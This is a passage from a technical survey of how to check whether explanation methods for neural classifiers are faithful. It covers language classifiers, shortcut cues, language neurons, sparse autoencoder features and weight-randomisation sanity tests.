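The same could happen with languages. Suppose a classifier starts with log-odds of 4 for German and subtracts 2 for every English word. It gives a German sentence a probability of 0.982 of being German, and a ten-word English sentence a probability of almost zero. It makes few mistakes and uses real evidence about language, but German words have no effect on its output, so a faithful method gives each one a score of zero.

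In the nine-token sentence about the report, with eight numbers added, every token would score zero. Picking one at random would select a German word 47 per cent of the time, the chance level. The designer would conclude that the method had failed, even though it had described the classifier correctly. The method would appear to succeed when explaining "English" on an English sentence, because every English word would score 2.

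A designer can test for this behaviour by giving the classifier a text made only of numbers. A confident answer would suggest that the classifier has a default answer. BERT rarely trains on such texts, so it is best to try several and compare the results with those for the French and Polish sentences.

Faber and colleagues also warn that a trivial explanation, such as a list of a point's nearest neighbours, can match the planted pattern without reflecting what the network does. In a German sentence, highlighting the shortest words would work just as well, since most of them are German. Another objection is that a poorly trained network may not have learned the pattern at all, in which case failing to find it isn't a flaw in the explanation method. High accuracy on German and English addresses this last objection but not the other two.

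*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* recommends using synthetic data that avoids these problems rather than abandoning known answers. It tests several gradient-based methods and two methods made for graphs on three such synthetic tasks, which its code calls infection, community and saturation.

*BAGEL* likewise notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth. It describes a measure that doesn't need one: the evaluator keeps the highlighted features, varies all the others, and records how well the model's prediction is preserved on average. For a German sentence, it would make sense to replace the other features with numbers, because random words would add evidence about language. If the model still predicts German when only a quotation mark is left, it is probably relying on the quotation mark, unless it also predicts German for numbers alone.

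### Place names in translated German

The closest evidence that BERT picks up such shortcuts comes from the harder task of distinguishing original German from German translated from Spanish, on the same kind of text. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, trained classifiers to do this on about 42,000 paragraphs from the European Parliament, half original and half translated, averaging 80 tokens each. Translations differ subtly from original texts, and linguists call these differences translationese.

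A fine-tuned BERT reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, while an older type of classifier using 108 hand-designed features reached 73.2 per cent. To find out what BERT had learned, the researchers applied Integrated Gradients and averaged each token's scores over the test set.

The twenty highest-scored tokens for "translated" included *nicaragua*, *bilbao* and *colombia*. In another BERT model, which had first learned to predict the 108 features, the list included *spanien* ("Spain"), *barcelona* and *spanischen* ("Spanish"). For "original", BERT's list contained *stuttgart* and *wald* ("forest"), a common ending of German place names. The classifiers seem to have partly learned which places Spanish and German speakers talk about.

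It isn't always obvious which cues are shortcuts. A bullet point scored highly for original German and a semicolon for translated German. Either might result from how someone prepared the files. But the researchers also suggest that Spanish writers may join clauses with semicolons more often than Germans do, and that translators keep them. The past tense *sagte* ("said") might also score highly because translators prefer a written style. The attribution scores can't answer these questions, which are about Spanish and German rather than the model.

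If the explanations had been scored against known features of translated style, *bilbao* would have counted as an error, although it was one of the study's most useful findings. The number *1732* is among the top twenty tokens for original texts, which suggests that a token can make the list through a few high scores. The lists therefore show that place names can strongly affect an answer, but not how many answers depend on them.

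### How much do topic and names explain?

In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this on the same data. Three of them had worked on the earlier study, so their paper is a follow-up rather than independent confirmation.

They began by sorting the paragraphs into topics with programs that never received the labels. If topic $i$ contains $O_i$ original and $T_i$ translated paragraphs, and there are $N$ paragraphs in all, the alignment between topics and labels is

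$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max(O_i, T_i).$$

The alignment is the accuracy of someone who knows only each paragraph's topic and always guesses the more common label for that topic. Suppose 300 paragraphs fall into three topics of 100, with 80, 50 and 30 originals. The guesses are right for 80, 50 and 70 paragraphs, so the alignment is (80 + 50 + 70)/300, or 0.67. If the two labels were equally common overall, an alignment of 0.5 would mean that knowing the topic doesn't help.

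One program, LDA, produced alignments from 0.55 to just under 0.62 when the researchers varied the number of topics between 2 and 500. Another, BERTopic, set the number automatically at 207 and reached 0.62. Borah and colleagues call this value a "topic floor" and recommend using it instead of 0.5 as the baseline for this dataset, and BERT's 92 per cent is far above it.

The researchers describe 0.62 as an upper bound on what topic can predict, but this depends on how the programs divide the texts into topics. If every paragraph were its own topic, the alignment would be 1. A classifier trained on the labels could also find differences in subject matter that the programs miss. The researchers acknowledge that the figure doesn't show that BERT used topics.

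They then measured the effect of names by replacing them with markers for places, people and organisations. Accuracy fell from 92 to 89 per cent when names were masked in both the training and the test data. A model trained on unmasked texts scored 90 per cent on masked ones. Names therefore helped, but only slightly. When the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or adverb, a smaller BERT still reached 78 per cent, so grammar alone provides much of the information needed to tell the languages apart.

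On a hand-labelled sample of 800 sentences, the program that found the names missed more than half of them, and about a third of what it marked was wrong. The three-point drop in accuracy could therefore understate the effect of names, or include the loss of useful words that the program masked by mistake. Retraining also lets a model replace one cue with another, so the drop doesn't measure how heavily the original model relied on names.

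After masking, Spanish place names disappeared from the list for translated texts, and more past-tense verbs replaced them. The list for originals still included *Alpen* ("Alps"), and the bullet point had moved to the top, so masking removed one suspected shortcut but left others in place.

The topic measure needs a change before it can work on German and English. The two languages share so few words that a topic program would probably sort the sentences by language, and the alignment would be close to 1. A designer could instead take Europarl's English text for both stretches, the one that supplied Böck's German sentences and the one that supplied the English sentences, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Because both texts would be in English, the classifier's accuracy would show how well subject matter and names could distinguish the two sets.

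### Planted shortcuts

When shortcuts occur naturally in the data, researchers have to work out what the model used before they can judge an explanation. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented tokens as shortcuts and checking that the model relied on them. They worked with two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

The simplest shortcut was a single token. The second worked only if the text also contained another special token. In the third, two tokens appeared in every planted text and their order determined the label. The researchers also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

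The planted examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger, but BERT's average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the very top for BERT, as a range across the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
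| LIME, 3,000 samples | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 69–99 | 50–62 | 47–71 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 28–79 | 27–47 | 14–27 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |

The mask baseline replaces each token with the special token that hides words in BERT's pre-training, and the padding baseline uses the one that fills up short texts. LIME replaced the tokens it removed with the marker for unknown words.

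The length of the gradient vector performed best here, though it was among the weakest methods in Poerner and colleagues' mixed documents. One likely reason is that a planted text has only one important clue, so it matters little that the method doesn't give positive or negative signs. The networks also differed, and on an LSTM the same method found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, while gradient multiplied by input always found the single token. This table alone is therefore not enough to choose a method for mixed German–English documents.

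The results also give a reason to be cautious about the place-name finding, because Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline, which often missed even a single planted token. Averaging over thousands of paragraphs may have evened out some of the errors, but the masking experiment is stronger evidence that the names mattered.

Bastings and colleagues tested one trained copy of each model and caution that other shortcuts might give different results. An invented token that always determines the label is also a cleaner signal than most natural cues, so a method that finds it might still miss a stray quotation mark. A method that misses even the token is unlikely to be much use for finding such a cue.

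The same procedure would work on German and English. The designer adds one invented token to some randomly chosen sentences and labels them "German", then adds a second invented token to other sentences and labels them "English". The label contradicts the actual language in about half of these sentences. A classifier trained on ordinary data should predict the assigned label for almost none of those contradictory sentences, while one trained on data with the planted tokens should predict it for nearly all of them.

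The best test uses English sentences that the classifier labels "German" because of the invented token. Nothing else in these sentences supports that label, so the explanation should rank the token highest. In a German sentence with the same token, the model could be using the token, the German words or both, so the designer should leave such sentences out.

### Repairing the German–English data

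The most important fix is to use the same sentences in both languages. If every German sentence is paired with its English translation, the debate about tankers appears equally often under both labels, and a ship's name no longer predicts either one. The two sentences in a pair must be either both in the training set or both in the test set. If only the German sentence were in the training set, the name would still predict "German" during training. Keeping whole debates together would be safer still, because the test would then cover new subjects.

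Matching German and English sentences by line number would not work on the files Böck prepared, because splitting the text into one sentence per line produced about 8 per cent more German sentences than English ones. If the difference is spread evenly, German line 15,000 corresponds to roughly English line 13,800. The designer should select pairs from the original aligned files before any further splitting.

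Translation pairs don't remove differences in length, because the German sentence will usually split into more tokens than its translation. Cutting all sentences to the same number of tokens removes total length as a cue. The share of tokens that are word fragments will still differ, but a vocabulary built from both languages would reduce this.

Pairing already balances names that both languages spell the same way, such as *Bilbao*. Names that they spell differently, such as *Spanien* and *Spain*, are real evidence of language. Masking names is therefore less important in paired data, and it can introduce a new shortcut. If a program finds 40 per cent of the names in German but 80 per cent in English, the marker that replaces them will be twice as common in English. The designer should keep only pairs with the same number of markers on both sides.

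Quotation marks, dashes, bullet points and apostrophes need to follow the same style in both languages. Removing apostrophes altogether would also remove evidence of the English possessive, but English sentences contain plenty of other evidence of their language. A subtler difference is translation style, since one sentence in a pair may be original and the other translated. Taking half of the pairs from speeches given in German and half from speeches given in English could balance this. The corpus used in the translation studies records the direction of translation, and it stops before 2004 because the supposed source text in later proceedings may itself be a translation.

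None of these repairs proves that a classifier uses language, so the designer should also test it with the suspected cues swapped between languages. Böck's existing classifier could be tested this way without retraining. Its German training sentences came from the first part of the proceedings and its English ones from the second, and the parallel corpus also contains German sentences from the second part and English sentences from the first.

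| Test sentences | Answer if the model uses language | Answer if the model uses subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| German, first stretch | German | German |
| English, second stretch | English | English |
| English, first stretch | English | German |
| German, second stretch | German | English |

Only the last two rows help us distinguish between the explanations. If accuracy on these rows stayed near 99.67 per cent, subject matter could not be deciding many answers. If the classifier relied entirely on subject matter, accuracy on these rows would fall towards zero.

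Punctuation needs a separate swap, because it would follow the language in all four rows. The designer can put English quotation marks into German sentences and German ones into English sentences, without changing the words, and measure the change in log-odds. A drop from 6.0 to 5.9 would mean that the marks hardly matter, while a drop to 1.0 would show that most of the model's confidence depended on them, even though its answer would still be "German". The designer could then retrain the classifier on cleaned text, or keep it and add quotation marks to the answer key, so that explanation methods get credit for highlighting them.

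## Can language serve as the known answer for explanations of a model's inner parts?

Some explanations name a part inside the model, rather than scoring the words of a text, and claim that it stands for something, as in "this neuron fires on German text". Such claims are easy to check when they concern language, because anyone can determine whether a text is German without using the model. Few other subjects are as easy to check. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a simple automatic test for text about fantasy games would be difficult to define.

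A Transformer's neurons are numbers that the feed-forward network in each layer computes for every token. A neuron fires on a token when its value is above zero or some other threshold. Most research on language neurons uses models trained to predict the next token of a text, not to tell languages apart. The test's designer therefore knows which tokens are German, but not whether any single part of the model represents German. We can test a claim to have found such a part, but a search that finds none may be right.

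### Precision, recall and intervention

If a neuron stands for German, it should fire only on German, it should fire on all German, and changing it should change how the model handles German. Precision measures how well the neuron meets the first condition, and recall measures the second. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a test are German:

| | German tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 720 | 80 |
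| Neuron doesn't fire | 280 | 8,920 |

The neuron fires 800 times, and 720 of those tokens are German, so its precision is 0.90. It fires on 720 of the 1,000 German tokens, so its recall is 0.72. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.72}{0.90 + 0.72} = 0.80.$$

Precision depends on how common German is in the test. If only 1,000 tokens in a million tokens of web text were German, the same neuron would still fire on 720 German tokens, but also on 8,880 others, so its precision would be 7.5 per cent.

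An imperfect score can also mean the label is slightly wrong. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, suggest that a neuron with high precision and low recall may represent something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. A neuron with low precision and high recall may represent something broader.

A high F1 score can mislead if the test includes too little of the other text that makes a neuron fire. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen non-title tokens to affect the score. A neuron tested only on German and English could likewise fire on Dutch without anyone noticing.

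Looking at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is even less reliable. One neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' study responded to many unrelated phrases, but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters *he* in German words starting with *Schönhe*. Someone who read only those examples might have called it a German neuron.

### A German neuron in a small model

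Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a better candidate in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. For each neuron, the researchers collected 10,000 values on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament. They chose a threshold using 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 of 0.97.

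If the neuron's precision and recall were both 0.97, it fired on 97 per cent of the German tokens and 3 per cent of the English ones. In text that is only 1 per cent German, its precision would fall to about 25 per cent. The comparison with English also doesn't show whether the neuron responds to German specifically or to any language other than English.

To test whether the model used the neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed its value at its average on English text and measured the model's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. On German text, the loss rose by more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent rise would, for example, lower a token's probability from 0.25 to about 0.22. The researchers don't report the figure for English, where one would expect little change because the replacement value is typical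 of English text.

The neuron directly raised the probability of common German tokens and had almost no direct effect on common English tokens. It also enabled neurons in later layers to continue familiar German sequences. Fixing the neuron's value more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token sequences. The researchers chose sequences that depended heavily on the neuron, so this figure doesn't describe German text in general.

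Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Holding the activation of one neuron constant at a time mostly made no noticeable difference to the loss on either language. Either the later layers didn't use these neurons, or other neurons supplied the same information. Holding several constant at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

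Neuron 669 could detect German before the model relied on it. Its F1 was already 0.9 at the thirteenth saved copy of the model, but at the twentieth copy, holding its value constant raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent. By the hundredth copy, the increase had passed 10 per cent. Judged by precision and recall, the neuron would have looked almost the same at copies 20 and 100, although its effect on the loss had grown more than twentyfold.

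Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on French neurons and also checked other text. Setting one neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8 per cent and barely affected other kinds of text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French rose by only 0.2 per cent. The effect may be smaller because the larger model has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000 and can spread the same function across more of them. A large model may therefore use a neuron's information even if setting that neuron to zero has little effect.

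### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons don't have a single meaning. In Bricken and colleagues' model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents German as the direction (1, 0), Korean as (0, 1) and Arabic as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron fires on German and Arabic, and the second on Korean and Arabic, so neither corresponds to a single language. If a token produces the values (3, 4), we could describe it as five units of Arabic, or as three units of German plus four of Korean. Both descriptions reproduce the values exactly. Since a token rarely belongs to two languages, the Arabic description is more likely to be right.

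A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for such descriptions. It takes a vector $x$ from inside the language model and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, which plays the part that "five units of Arabic" did in the example. There are usually many more features than neurons. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

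$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation, so that only a few features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In the example, the Arabic description has a total of 5 and the mixed one 7, so the penalty would favour Arabic. It would do so even if the token really were a mixture of German and Korean, so assuming that few features are present at a time can lead to the wrong description.

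The language model's weights don't change. The autoencoder gets no labels for the language of a text, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to do this: finding the inputs that activate a feature most, and changing the model's vectors along the feature's direction.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 8 billion vectors from a Transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Of the 4,096 features in the version they studied most closely, one appeared to fire on Arabic script. To test this, they gave every token a score based on how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the model's training data as a whole:

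$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}.$$

A computer can recognise Arabic script from its characters, so the test identifies the script rather than the language. Farsi and Urdu use the same script and also activate the feature. The test could not tell German from English, because they share an alphabet, so labelled texts are needed for those languages.

Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic-script token as on any other. If the German neuron's precision and recall were equal, it was only about 32 times as likely to fire on a German token as on an English one, even though its F1 of 0.97 looks more impressive than 81 per cent.

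The feature was also more specific when it fired strongly. Arabic script accounted for 25 per cent of its weakest activations and 98 per cent of those above 5. A threshold of 5 would thus give much higher precision but would miss more Arabic.

Its recall was weaker. In a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the prefix *al-* ("the"), but another Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those tokens. When the model split a character into two tokens, the feature usually fired only on the second. To summarise precision and recall in one number, Bricken and colleagues correlated the feature's activity with their test for Arabic script over 40 million tokens and found a correlation of 0.74. If several features share a language, each can have low recall even though the group misses very little.

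Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the continuation fitted the feature's label. The autoencoder had no information about the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence for the label. They acknowledge choosing features that were easy to test, so the result doesn't show how many other features have such clear meanings.

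### Languages in larger models

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1. They used ten languages, including English, French and Korean but not German. Each sentence appeared in all ten, so differences in subject matter could not explain why a feature fired on only one language.

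For each feature, they took its average activation in one language and subtracted its average across the other nine:

$$\nu = \mu_{\text{language}} - \mu_{\text{others}}.$$

A feature with a high $\nu$ is a good candidate, but the measure can't replace precision and recall. A feature that averages 5 in French and zero elsewhere has a $\nu$ of 5 for French, whether its value is 5 on every French token or 50 on a tenth of them. Its recall would be 100 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

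A feature can also have a high $\nu$ for French and still respond more to Spanish. If it averages 6 in French, 9 in Spanish and zero in the other eight languages, its average over the nine languages other than French is 1, and $\nu$ for French is again 5. Such overlaps occurred in six layers of the smaller Gemma model, where the feature ranked second for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

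Deng and colleagues next tested whether the features responded only to individual words. They replaced the final noun of a sentence with its translation into another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish features more strongly after a Spanish beginning than on its own, and it activated the features for its own language less strongly. The effect was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features therefore depended on the surrounding text as well as on the noun.

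The answer key is harder to define for mixed-language text. Suppose a German feature fires on an English noun in a German sentence. If evaluators label each word by its own language, they would count this as a false alarm, even though the feature may correctly represent the language of the sentence. They should decide in advance whether "German" refers to the word or its context. The choice matters less when the text mixes whole sentences instead of single words.

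To test whether the models used the features, Deng and colleagues removed each vector's component along a feature's direction. If $\hat{d}$ is that direction with length 1, the new vector is

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{T}x.$$

Removing a language's top two features raised the loss much more in that language than in others. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the features are redundant, so that each can partly replace the other when only one is removed. Such redundancy is a good reason to test removing features in groups before concluding that a model doesn't use them.

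The researchers also used the features to make models switch languages. They added a "steering vector", the difference between a model's average vectors for two languages, but only at tokens where the original language's features were active. When they did this in three layers, the model continued in the requested language 72 to 97 per cent of the time. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, the success rate was higher than with an ordinary steering vector in one layer. These results mainly support the features as detectors, because the features determined where the vector was added, while the vector changed the language. The removal experiment is better evidence that the features affect the output.

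### Features in untrained models

A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. This comparison applies the idea behind the parameter-randomisation test to a model's inner parts.

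A language model then wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. It used this description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples had activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

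Even in a model with random weights, *der* usually has the same starting vector each time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for *der* although the model has learned nothing about German. In untrained models, Heap and colleagues found features for single words such as *papers* and *trainers*. Another feature fired on *Fest* in names like *Comic Fest*, and its description included parts of surnames and words of foreign origin. A reader could easily conclude from such a description that the model knows something about languages, which it doesn't.

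Measuring recall would expose the simplest false language feature. If *der* makes up 3 per cent of the tokens in German text, a feature that fires only on *der* has almost perfect precision but a recall of 3 per cent. False results from a search with labelled data are harder to detect, because the search could find a direction that separates many German tokens from English ones even when their vectors are random. The evaluator should therefore run the same search on a randomised copy of the model and report how much better the trained model does.

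Quirke and colleagues' results provide a partial comparison of this kind. Their German neurons mostly appeared around the tenth saved copy of the model, when it also learned to predict text, so training must have produced them. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single words, but could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer difference between trained and random models when the models were small, so this control may be weak evidence about large ones.

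Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most features in random models still responded to only one or a few. Some features in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as one would expect of a feature for German. The researchers argue that high average scores for descriptions don't prove that autoencoders have found something a model learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders never do.

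The best reply to the objection is to remove features and measure the effect. A random model predicts text so badly that removing a feature can't selectively worsen its predictions of German. If removing a feature from a trained model worsens its predictions of German but not English, and removing random directions of similar strength doesn't have this effect, the model is using information that matters for German.

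### Shared spellings and a known direction

Words that German and English spell the same way, such as *war*, can help show whether a detector responds to context or only to the token. A detector that responds only to the token must respond to *war* the same way in both languages, while one that responds to the language of the text should fire on it in a German sentence but not in an English one. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron that fired on the word *return* only in the programming language Go. The randomised copy is still useful because even random attention can mix some information from neighbouring words into a token's vector.

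A German–English BERT classifier would provide an even better known answer, because its last step fixes one direction exactly. The log-odds of German are

$$s_G - s_E = C \cdot (w_G - w_E),$$

where $C$ is the final vector of the extra token at the front and $w_G$ and $w_E$ are the two rows of the final matrix $W$. If a feature has direction $d$, raising its activation by 1 while leaving the others unchanged adds $d \cdot (w_G - w_E)$ to the log-odds. A supposed German feature should therefore give a positive number, and an English one a negative number. Removing the component of $C$ along $w_G - w_E$ would make the log-odds zero and the probability of German exactly 0.5 for every text. In earlier layers, no such direction is known in advance, so there the evaluator still has to change the feature and run the rest of the model.

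## Does passing the check mean a method can be trusted elsewhere?

A program can pass a German–English check without consulting the classifier. The tokenizer in Böck's version of BERT splits many German words into pieces and marks each piece that continues a word. A program that highlights the marked pieces will find German in almost any document that contains it. In the pointing game, it would score close to 100 per cent on documents that the classifier labels as German.

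This program fails if every document must be explained for both classes, because it highlights German even when the class to explain is English. With an extra rule to highlight *the*, *of* and *and* when the class is English, it passes for both. But it still receives only the name of a class from the classifier, so its highlights would be the same if the classifier had learned to rely on quotation marks.

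### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' parameter-randomisation test catches programs like this. The evaluator runs the method on a text with the trained model, replaces the learned weights with random ones, runs the method on the same text again and compares the two sets of scores. If a method depends on what the model learned, the scores should change. The program's scores stay the same, so it fails.

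The evaluator has to explain the same class both times, because a classifier with random weights may label a German document as English. If the evaluator explained the predicted class, the program would then switch to highlighting *the* and *of*, and that change would look like sensitivity to the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. One starts with the last layer and works downwards until no learned weights remain. The other randomises a single layer at a time, to find out which layers an explanation depends on. Their second test shuffles the training labels, trains a new model on them until it has memorised more than 95 per cent, and compares its explanations with those for the original model. In a German–English version, about half of the German sentences would have the label "English", so *der* would no longer predict the label.

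The result can depend on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the scores when comparing them. Suppose four tokens score 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 before randomisation, and −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. Without the minus signs, the two rankings are identical, so their rank correlation is 1 and the method fails. With the signs, the rank correlation is −0.2 and the method passes.

This happened with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on images. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites Sundararajan and Taly's objection that Integrated Gradients passes once the comparison keeps the signs. For German and English, the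 signed comparison is the right one, because reversing a token's sign turns evidence for German into evidence for English.

### The test on a text classifier

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the test on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative sentiment. They randomised its layers from top to bottom, with ten random draws for each layer. They used the usual version of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the averaged slopes by the difference between the input and the baseline, and a variant that leaves out this multiplication.

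To compare the scores before randomisation, $a$, with those after it, $b$, they used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the same pattern of scores, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the same pattern with every sign reversed. The median was close to 0 for both variants, so both passed.

On images, the usual variant kept about twice as much similarity after randomisation as the other. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that multiplying by the pixels copies the outline of the picture into the explanation. For text, the software adds the products across the dimensions of a token's vector, so positive and negative products largely cancel out. They conclude that results for images don't transfer directly to text.

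The difference between images and text may be smaller than this suggests, because the researchers used a different measure for images, which compares local visual patterns. When they randomised the last layer, rank correlations for images also fell to nearly zero. The samples were small too, with single examples for the main results and ten for the averages.

A median near zero can also hide a strong relationship. Suppose the final vector $C$ of a German–English classifier is a fixed vector plus $g(x)\,u$, where $u$ is one direction and $g(x)$ grows with the amount of German in the text. Now replace only the last step, $w_G - w_E$, with a random vector $r$. The log-odds become

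$$\text{constant} + g(x)\,(u \cdot r).$$

For methods whose scores scale with the output, randomising the classifier multiplies every token's score by the same number, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The cosine similarity between the old and new scores is therefore 1 in about half of the draws and −1 in the other half, averaging about zero. This average does not indicate a fault in the method, because the randomised classifier still relies on the same words, with their effects reversed in about half of the draws. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. Evaluators should therefore report the individual values as well as the median.

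### Does the result depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objects that the task can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it. The two explanations then look alike even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the evaluator explains. To remove its influence, the evaluator can average over several tasks $t$:

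$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, P(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the explanation, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ the random model. A method depends on the model if this difference isn't zero.

In one experiment, researchers put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. The network answered correctly about 77 per cent of the time. In the published examples, explanations for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those for a random network covered both photographs. This was true of the plain gradient and also of Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

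A purely German sentence contains little except German words, so, as with the picture of a single digit, the explanations for a trained and a random classifier may overlap regardless of the method used. A mixed-language document resembles the pair of photographs, so it is the better choice for the randomisation test too.

### Why the scores cannot rank methods

Binder and colleagues object to using the randomisation test to choose the best of several methods. On three image networks, they compared it with a deletion test that replaces the 30 highest-scored regions of each picture with blurred copies and measures how far the output falls. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient methods on the deletion test but worse on the randomisation test.

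A method that returned new random scores each time would get nearly the best possible result in the randomisation test, because two unrelated sets of random numbers have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage in this test that is unrelated to faithfulness.

Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a token, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful method gives it a score near zero before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Take two groups of positive activations, $L$ and $S$, where every value in $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $S$, and combine them with random weights. If the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group matches or exceeds it is at most

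$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}} \right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent, so the inputs that produced the strongest activations will usually stay prominent in the explanation even though the new weights are random.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of an image network with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. BERT also has skip connections, so an evaluator who randomises a single BERT layer should first check how much the log-odds change, because a faithful explanation will change little if the classifier's output changes little.

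Neither critique rejects the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect. They acknowledge that their own deletion test produces unnatural images and depends on how the images are altered. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, also calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

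The randomisation test and the pointing game catch different faults. Random scores pass the first but do no better than chance in the second, while the program that highlights word pieces fails the first but beats chance in the second. A method can still pass both without identifying which words mattered. For example, a program could highlight dictionary words whenever the classifier's confidence is above 99 per cent, and return random scores otherwise. Its output depends on the weights, but only through that confidence.

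The parameter-randomisation test also needs adapting for models like ProtoTEx, where the explanation is part of the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a version that randomises the explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes.

### Gendered sentences

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a known-answer task from English sentences about the plots of well-known books. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions, 4,830 in all, and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so only those words can predict the label.

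In one of the two datasets, all gendered words change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other, only words that refer to the subject change, so the male version is "He touches the heart of his Aunt". *Aunt* is then no evidence for the label, and the model has to work out whom each gendered word refers to, which a German–English classifier doesn't have to do.

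The researchers trained different parts of BERT and a small network with a single attention layer. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

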